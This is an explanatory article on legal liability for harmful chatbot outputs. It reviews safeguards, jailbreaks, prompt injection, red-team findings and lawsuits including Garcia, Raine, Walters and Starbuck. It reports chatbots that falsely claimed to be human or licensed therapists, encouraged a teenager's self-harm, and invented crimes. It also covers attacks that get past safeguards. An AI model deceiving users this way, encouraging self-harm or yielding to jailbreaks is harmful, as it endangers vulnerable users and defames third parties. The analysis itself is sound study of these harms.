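# Who is responsible for harmful chatbot outputs: the duties of AI companies and the problem of manipulated models

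## How chatbots are restrained, how they are manipulated, and which laws apply

A chatbot answers users in conversation by running a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of its input. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, many of them for advice about their health or relationships. In July 2026, De Vynck's Washington Post article *Who takes responsibility for AI?* described a year of lawsuits in the United States and abroad alleging that chatbots encouraged people to hurt themselves or advised them on how to commit crimes. None had gone to trial by then.

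Legislatures, regulators and courts in North America, Europe and China are now deciding who is responsible for harmful chatbot outputs. Companies often argue that the user caused the harm by breaking the rules or tricking the model. The strength of that argument depends on what the company can control and what the user actually did.

A chatbot may involve two companies. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. But ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks, and other firms can build such a model into a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot. European and Chinese law use the term "provider" for the company responsible for a model or service, but each defines it differently.

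### Where a company can step in

A language model's answers come from statistical connections formed during training, not from rules written by programmers as in ordinary software, so engineers can't fix a bad answer by deleting the line that produced it. Companies instead use safeguards (measures that stop or limit harmful output), and they combine several because each one misses some harmful output.

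The earliest restraint is refusal training, in which the developer puts harmful requests to the model and rewards answers that decline. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. The models also direct people who express suicidal intent to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or the Samaritans in Britain. Models can also be trained to refuse only part of a request. With GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI adopted a training method that favours the most helpful answer within safety limits, which can mean a general answer without the dangerous detail.

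System instructions are another control. The deployer writes them, and the software places them before every conversation. They set the model's role and the subjects it should avoid. They are the most convenient control because the deployer can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. They are also one of the weaker controls, because the model processes them as text along with the user's messages, which can be long.

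Filters are separate from the main model. They are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that score the user's message and the chatbot's answer. OpenAI's classifiers automatically block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. Somebody has to choose the threshold for blocking, which can let harmful content through if it is too high or block harmless content if it is too low. OpenAI conceded that harmful content had got through, usually because a classifier scored it as less severe than it was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions many users who found that model's safeguards too broad.

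The remaining layers deal with users rather than single answers. By monitoring accounts, a company can notice patterns that don't show in any single message, if it keeps the messages. Anthropic required 30-day storage of customer data for Fable 5, at some commercial cost, so that it could study attacks on its safeguards and block them. Human reviewers may take over when monitoring finds something serious. At OpenAI, as of August 2025, conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others went to a small team that could ban the account. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might refer the case to the police. It did not refer users who might harm themselves, to respect their privacy.

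Monitoring and review have the legal side effect that a company cannot plead ignorance once its staff have read the conversation, unlike a toolmaker that never learns what its customers do with the tool.

### Who manipulates, and who gets hurt

Manipulation covers any input that leads a model to act against its developer's rules. A jailbreak is deliberate manipulation by a user who wants an answer that the safeguards should block. Cases differ a good deal in who manipulates the model and who is harmed, although news coverage tends to portray the manipulator as a persistent user.

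Sometimes the person who manipulates a chatbot is also the victim, as when someone in despair gets around a chatbot's refusals and acts on the answer. The company can then point to the victim's own conduct, as OpenAI has done in the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, but it built its suicide safeguards for people in despair.

When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to hurt someone else, the victim has done nothing wrong and may never have used the chatbot or accepted its terms of use. Any split of the blame is then between the company and the user, who may have no money to pay damages.

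Outsiders can also manipulate chatbots, which increasingly read web pages, emails and documents for users. A stranger can plant text there that the model processes as if it were an instruction. In these cases the user is innocent and may well be the one who loses money or data. The law firm Burges Salmon described how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users, and found two new weaknesses. In certain conditions, an attacker could control the session remotely and impersonate the user. The testers' trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

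The manipulator may also be a business. A deployer that builds on another company's model can switch off filters, write permissive system instructions or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer may never find out, and the deployer's customers may not know that the model ever had safeguards.

Some harm involves no manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In one of its examples, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, produce an answer that goes against the safeguards. The user has only kept talking, which is what the product is for. In another example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock.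 The company admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger and subtly reinforce the belief.

OpenAI has since reported progress in its own tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% drop in unsatisfactory responses after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. In May 2026 OpenAI published results for summaries that let the model take earlier warning signs into account later. With these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, did 52% better at giving safe responses in cases of harm to others and 39% better in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures are all relative, so a drop of 65 to 80% still leaves 20 to 35% of the earlier unsatisfactory responses.

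### How well the safeguards hold

Much of the independent evidence comes from red-teaming, or testing a model by attacking it as a hostile user would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has done this with the leading companies' cooperation. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded in December 2025 that they had found one for every system they tested. The answers these attacks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

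Although the attacks succeeded, some took much longer than others. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later model's safeguards took over seven hours and a new method.

Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that the same model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Lawsuits over suicide, shootings and sexual images concern those other kinds of harm, though Davies gave no separate time for any of them. Times also varied between companies, with some recent models taking around half an hour to break and others around five hours.

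Most of the difference in how well models resist attacks seems to come from money and effort. General capability seems to explain little of it, since in a public attack competition the models' scores on a demanding science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers and extra training.

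*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the American research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four AI models. Researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts about weapons and cyberattacks against the models under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, then calculated what an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one. The cost for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

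The dollar figures assume a low-effort attacker, but for some models real expertise multiplied the number of successful attacks tenfold. The researchers also held back some attacks, so the results show only that the two stronger models withstood this particular set. The finding that bears on the law is that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and a defence against each was already in use at a competing company.

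The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 despite the model's strong test results. Before its release on June 9, Anthropic's staff, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the reported trigger was Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had worked with officials on a system to detect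 and block jailbreak attempts.

Anthropic had objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It suspected that no company could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. In July Anthropic added that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. Judges will also lack such a framework when they must decide whether a safeguard failed badly or only slightly.

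Blocking more requests does not necessarily make a chatbot better. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that credits models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index does not yet cover non-consensual sexual images or sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user, although both come up in the legal disputes.

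All of these layers except training work only if the conversation passes through a company's servers. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer then sees no conversations to filter or review, has no accounts to ban, and cannot repair a weakness in copies that other people hold. The UK AI Security Institute found that users can cheaply remove trained refusals and disable any monitoring that came with the model. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training by someone else. A developer that releases weights therefore makes its main safety decisions before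 release, and it cannot comply with a law that requires it to watch for danger afterwards.

### The legal routes

Negligence law covers harm caused by carelessness. Claimants must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and that its failure to meet that duty caused their injury. It is unclear whether this duty applies to chatbots. *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, presents the view of Jane Bambauer, a scholar there, that much depends on how courts see the relationship between chatbot and user. If they see the two as strangers, the chatbot's answers resemble a book or a social media post, and liability for wrong information is rare. A professional's duties may apply if courts see the chatbot as more like a physician. Bambauer thinks courts should start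 by treating chatbot answers like search results. Many American states also apply comparative fault, which divides damages by each party's share of the blame, so a user's rule-breaking can reduce an award and in some states eliminate it.

Under product liability law, a maker may have to pay for harm caused by a design defect, which is a flaw that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, or by a failure to warn of a risk. It must also allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but that it should have expected. This law may not apply to a chatbot's output, because the output is words and American courts have generally not treated the ideas in a book as a product. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for content that others supply.

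Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A typical claim would be that a company advertised its chatbot as safe for children despite having evidence that it was not. In the United States, a state attorney general can usually bring such a case without waiting for an injured person to sue. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* lists false representations among the concerns in current chatbot disputes.

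Under regulation with fines, a statute sets duties in advance, such as testing a model before release. An agency can fine a company that neglects these duties even if nobody has been harmed yet. The fine normally goes to the state, so it may deter the company without compensating any victim.

Criminal liability is the hardest to establish because prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious crimes, usually have to show a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. A model is not a legal person, so they would have to look for that state of mind among the people at the company. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over a campus shooting, for which the company denies responsibility.

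### The dispute at its strongest

David Sacks, until recently one of the White House's top AI advisers, defended the companies in May 2026 by comparing AI developers to Microsoft, which is not liable when a money launderer uses Excel. He argued that AI developers are in no position to know exactly how people use their products either. The red-teaming evidence supports the companies' case better than this comparison does. By December 2025, the British testers had broken every system they had attacked. Fable 5 came through its pre-release tests in 2026 without a universal jailbreak, but a narrower one was found within days of the launch. If a company must pay whenever somebody gets past its safeguards, it is liable for something that no company can currently prevent. Its safest course is then to refuse far more requests, including those from people who ask about medicines or chemistry for honest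 reasons. A user who works for hours to defeat a refusal has also made a choice, and the information is sometimes freely available elsewhere.

The families' side answers that a chatbot, unlike Excel, talks back. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for several of them, told De Vynck that a chatbot feels like a personal relationship and generally isolates the user. The companies have also published that jailbreaks will happen and that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which makes it hard to call these failures a surprise. They hold the logs, set the thresholds and decide which harms get the expensive defences. If two companies can raise the cost of an attack above $14,000, a rival whose model breaks for $58 can hardly claim that better protection was technically impossible.

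The impossibility of perfect safeguards therefore doesn't by itself protect companies from liability. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, and a defective design claim often depends on whether a safer design was feasible. FAR.AI's prices for attackers' effort give a court a basis for comparison when the harm involves weapons or hacking. They help little when a safeguard weakens over months of ordinary conversation, because there is no attacker whose effort could be priced.

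## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot a product or a speaker?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. According to Garcia, he spent ten months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app and became addicted to them. The case involves no jailbreak. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the wave of lawsuits that followed.

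The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both founders had worked and later returned. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their motions to dismiss and let nearly the whole case go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). At that stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's facts, if true, would support a plausible claim, so Conway assumed the truth of many allegations that Garcia had not yet had to prove.

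### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI offers companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with a user. These chatbots, called Characters, imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Its Characters stuttered in text, typed "Uhm", and displayed the moving dots that show someone is typing. Many insisted that they were real people when users asked.

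Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also used a Character labelled as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

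In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys Character what it would think if he came home to it right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide shortly afterwards. Those last messages don't mention death, so a filter that scored each message separately could easily have passed them. Earlier conversations had touched on suicide, according to the complaint.

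### Which claims survived

Conway dismissed one claim outright, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct must target the plaintiff or happen in her presence. Garcia's claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death went forward. So did a claim that the sexual conversations broke a Florida law against simulating sex online for a viewer under 16. Conway kept the founders in the case provisionally and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had authority over them.

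The negligence ruling matters most for other chatbot cases. Florida law doesn't ordinarily hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide without custody of that person, such as a hospital has over a patient, and Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell. Conway still found a duty of care, because anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, has to reduce it or take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app, and Conway thought that was enough. A court that follows this reasoning can skip Jane Bambauer's question of whether chatbot and user are more like strangers or like doctor and patient, because the duty comes from creating the risk.

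The deceptive-practices claim survived on narrower grounds than Garcia wanted. She had objected to Characters that claimed to be human and to Characters that claimed to be licensed therapists. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist's licence was real, so the judge relied on his belief that the Characters were real people.

### The free speech defence

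The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred every claim. They relied on their users' right to receive the chatbot's words, not on any right of their own to speak. Conway agreed that they could raise their users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor raise the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer.

But the right to receive speech only helps the defendants if the output is speech. They compared Characters to the people a player meets in a video game and to other users on social media, since courts have protected both. Conway answered that they had to explain how Characters are like either one. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and the defendants hadn't explained why words that a language model puts together do the same.

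Conway's doubt came from a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett imagined a platform that lets a language model decide which posts are hateful, and asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made any expressive choice. Her question was not part of the court's holding. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to Barrett's example than to an editor's decision. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

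The law professor Eric Goldman wrote scathingly in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question was who is speaking. He suspected that the defendants had relied on listeners' rights to avoid calling themselves the publisher, a label that would hurt them in a defamation suit. The free speech group FIRE asked Conway to let an appeals court take up the question immediately, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new medium influence the law that follows.

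Goldman is probably right that chatbot output is speech, but that doesn't mean Garcia had to lose. Defamation and fraud are also speech, and courts award damages for both. If Conway had called the output speech, she would have had to consider how much protection it deserves when the listener is 14 and the complaint is partly about missing age checks. The argument is now before another federal court, where the widow of a man killed at Florida State University argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

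### Dividing the app from its ideas

The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service, so product liability law didn't apply. The classic examples of products in American law are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs, and courts have been reluctant to treat ideas the same way. One court rejected a claim that a video game inspired a stabbing, and another refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

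Conway followed a Florida trial court's decision in a case where a person injured in a crash said that Lyft's app had distracted a Lyft driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea it conveyed. Conway sorted Garcia's complaints in the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its Characters behave like people. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

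Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. Goldman called the line between design and expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because design choices are themselves a form of expression.

His objection is stronger for some features than for others. A company can add an age check or a reporting button without changing the text its Characters produce. Human mannerisms are much harder to classify, because a stutter or a claim to be a real person exists only as text. These mannerisms also best explain why a boy might fall in love with a chatbot. Garcia's most persuasive account of what went wrong therefore relies on the feature that a court would have had the most trouble classifying under Conway's distinction between design and speech. State laws on companion chatbots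 now cover some of these features, which leaves judges fewer to classify.

### Why Google stayed in

Google asked Conway to dismiss it from the case because it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia's case against Google started with events in 2021, when Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers working on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

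Conway accepted two theories of Google's liability. The first was that Google made a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google, that Google contributed technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Conway found that Google's own research into the dangers of its models could show knowledge, and that its computing services counted as help because Google had tailored them to one customer.

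Conway let Garcia's component claim against Google proceed because of the alleged closeness between Google and Character Technologies. She wrote that the claim would have failed if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had published. A developer that sells standard access to its model to thousands of businesses could argue that it has no such tie to any of them. The order is therefore narrower than Goldman feared. He worried that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for whatever they build, which would push developers to keep their models to themselves.

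### The settlement

No court tested these theories against evidence. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit for good cause, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement included the founders and Google. According to KEYT, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available.

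So no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or what share of the damages Google should pay. Conway's order remains one trial judge's ruling based on unproven allegations, and other judges may follow or ignore it.

Google's share of the liability has come to matter more in practice since then. On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to arrange a court-supervised sale. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and expected to wind the app down if no workable bid came in. A family that wins against a bankrupt start-up may collect very little unless a richer defendant, such as Google, is also liable.

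### Section 230: who wrote the answer?

Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, the law that American internet companies usually invoke first. Section 230's key sentence bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". So if someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person but not Meta, Facebook's owner.

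The outcome then depends on who counts as the content provider. The statute's definition covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*).

A chatbot company can argue that users write the prompts, other people wrote the training text, and the company only supplies a tool that handles every request alike. Courts have protected websites whose tools were neutral in that sense. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues for extending this protection to generative AI, citing those precedents and a 2023 Supreme Court decision that Twitter was not liable for recommending terrorist content to users. But that decision concerned aiding and abetting, and the content came from Twitter's users. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably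 keep extending the law as far as they can. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to rule out immunity for AI companies, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

The opposing argument is that a chatbot's answer often contains statements nobody has made before. *Defamation by chatbot*, in the Daily Journal, cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met elsewhere, and that this has never excused them from liability for libel. Volokh takes the same view of Starbuck's suit against Google in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which also discusses why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

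The words "in whole or in part" favour the plaintiffs because they allow for two creators, so the company can be one even when a user wrote the prompt. How much of the harmful content came from the prompt should still matter. A user who pastes in a libel and asks for better spelling has supplied the harmful part, while one who asks for a summary of a lawsuit and gets an invented crime has supplied none of it. Sewell's case falls somewhere between, since he helped set the romantic scene but the model wrote its own side of the conversation.

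Several 2026 rulings bear on this question, but they concern advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, not conversations. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) covers a group of lawsuits by people who lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing scam ads.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, on March 24, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images itself. Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have produced the language "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was still Meta's creation. That nearly answers whether a company is responsible for output that a user prompted, though the ruling rests only on alleged facts. Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that software, not a person, had reviewed the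 ads. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to screen ads that way and could not then claim ignorance.

The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg dismissed a nearly identical suit under Section 230. The plaintiffs had complained that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, which the scammers alone had written.

Seeborg eventually dismissed *Bouck* on June 11, under a 1998 statute that blocks certain state-law suits over securities fraud. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the false statements, and that argument brought their suit within the statute. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, on the same ground.

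According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), Blavin and Nguyen find that courts in recent cases have been more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks for early dismissal. A chatbot company cannot tell from any of the four Meta cases what would happen after a trial.

### Walters: a reader who didn't believe it

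Two days before Conway's order, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia without having to deny that ChatGPT had produced a falsehood. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The chatbot first responded that it could not open the link he provided. After more requests, it produced an account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Tedone (2026) writes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the allegation was a complete fabrication.

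Riehl had unusually good reason to doubt ChatGPT's claim about Walters, which hurt Walters's defamation case. Goldman (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. He established within 90 minutes that the claim was false, and he never published it.

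The court had earlier refused to dismiss the suit and gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. An expert for OpenAI testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", the ABA Journal reported.

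The other two grounds concerned fault and damages. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn wrote that Walters could not show even negligence, because the company worked to reduce false outputs and warned users that they would still occur. They added that he could not recover damages on the facts. The reasoning behind the win is broad, but the facts are unusual, since most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger don't have Riehl's inside knowledge.

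### Starbuck: a company that had notice

Google tried to use *Walters* to end a larger suit in Delaware, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but on July 24, 2026 Adams (2026) refused to dismiss it. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, listed 22 statements that he says Google's AI products made about him between August and October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault and rape, and claims that he had been convicted of assault and had pleaded guilty over a shooting. Google did not contend that any of the statements was true.

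Google pointed to its warnings about accuracy. Judge Adams replied that she had no evidence of what the warnings said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. The Georgia court had that evidence because it ruled after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck had a further argument that Walters lacked, because he had complained publicly to Google as early as December 2023 and sent its legal department two letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared. As a public figure, he must eventually prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and the letters are a plausible start toward proving it.

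As further evidence, Starbuck says that Google's chatbot generated admissions that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that manipulative inputs had produced the admission of bias, and that a plaintiff who calls the chatbot a habitual liar can't also rely on its statements.

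Adams would not assume manipulation at that stage, because she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour and Delaware's unusually low bar requires only that a claim be possible. A language model has no dependable knowledge of its developer's motives, so the confession is weak evidence of anything. But whether the model was manipulated is a question of fact, and Google can answer it more easily than Starbuck if it kept the logs. The ruling did not address Section 230, and Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

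### What a warning can do

False statements, such as the accusation against Walters, damage a person's reputation only if somebody believes them. A warning that the chatbot invents things makes that less likely, and a sceptical reader can also check the claim. The warning gives less protection once the company knows about a particular falsehood, because readers can't tell from a general notice about errors which sentence is wrong.

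The injury in *Garcia* arose differently, because Sewell did not have to accept any factual claim to become attached to a Character that answered at any hour and called him its love. Garcia did allege that he thought the Characters were real, and a notice might have helped, but the Characters denied being chatbots when users asked. A notice also cannot check a user's age or switch off sexual content. Under American product law, a maker is generally expected to fix a danger when a reasonable fix exists, rather than label it.

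In Florida, a plaintiff cannot win a failure-to-warn claim if they ignored the label or already knew the risk, because a better warning would have changed nothing. The defendants wanted Garcia to show a history of reading warnings or monitoring her son's technology. Conway found no such requirement and accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Goldman asked whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the one using the app.

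That question also weakens the company's case. A notice that appears only inside the app reaches the child, who may be the person least able to act on it, but not the parent, who could. It does not help a stranger whom a user decides to attack. Terms of use have the same limits, but OpenAI argues in *Raine v. OpenAI* that a teenager's breach of them helps to excuse the company.

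## Raine v. OpenAI: the defence that the user broke the rules

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August in San Francisco. They say that ChatGPT gave their son instructions and encouragement. OpenAI answered in November that he had misused the product. Under California law, misuse sometimes excuses a manufacturer completely, but more often it only reduces what the manufacturer pays. Which of these applies depends mostly on whether the company should have expected the misuse.

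### What the parents allege

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives the family's account and quotes the chat logs at length. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness and anxiety, and in December he said he found it calming to know he could end his life. From January it answered his questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. He told it about four attempts between March 22 and April 4. Hours after reporting the third, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out.

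OpenAI's moderation software scored the messages as they arrived. By the family's count, it flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with over 90% confidence, and the weekly number of flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats, had recorded that Adam was 16. The Raines say that no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted them. On the last night he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which the software scored at 0% for self-harm risk, and only a system that took the earlier months of conversation into account could have recognised the danger.

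The family also blames the rules OpenAI wrote for the model. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec. Under the new rules, the assistant should offer crisis resources but "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

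Edelson PC describes this as scrapping a ban on discussing suicide to keep users engaged. The 2022 text it quotes seems narrower, since it covers content that promotes suicide, and someone who confides a suicidal thought is not asking for that. The later rules still prohibited the assistant from encouraging or enabling self-harm, which the alleged answers plainly did. The family therefore has a stronger case that the safeguards failed than that OpenAI told the model to behave this way. But by instructing the model never to quit the conversation, OpenAI removed the simplest backstop for when the other safeguards failed.

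The Raines also criticise OpenAI's testing, citing reports that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation for GPT-4o into one week. They infer from OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which the model got a perfect score for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested the same model over several rounds of conversation, the score fell to 73.5%. If the inference is right, OpenAI approved the model based on a test that left out extended conversations like Adam's.

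### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI dated these thoughts to age 11 and pointed to a medication that Adam said had made his depression worse. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his repeated cries for help, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

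Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the rules that OpenAI says Raine broke. They required him to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and barred him from using it for suicide or self-harm and from bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The company also accuses the family of quoting selectively from the transcripts, which it gave to the court in full under seal.

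In the part of its answer that TechSpot quotes, OpenAI blames the harm, "in whole or in part", on Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. With this wording, OpenAI can argue that it owes nothing if his misuse was the whole cause, or less if it was only part of the cause.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

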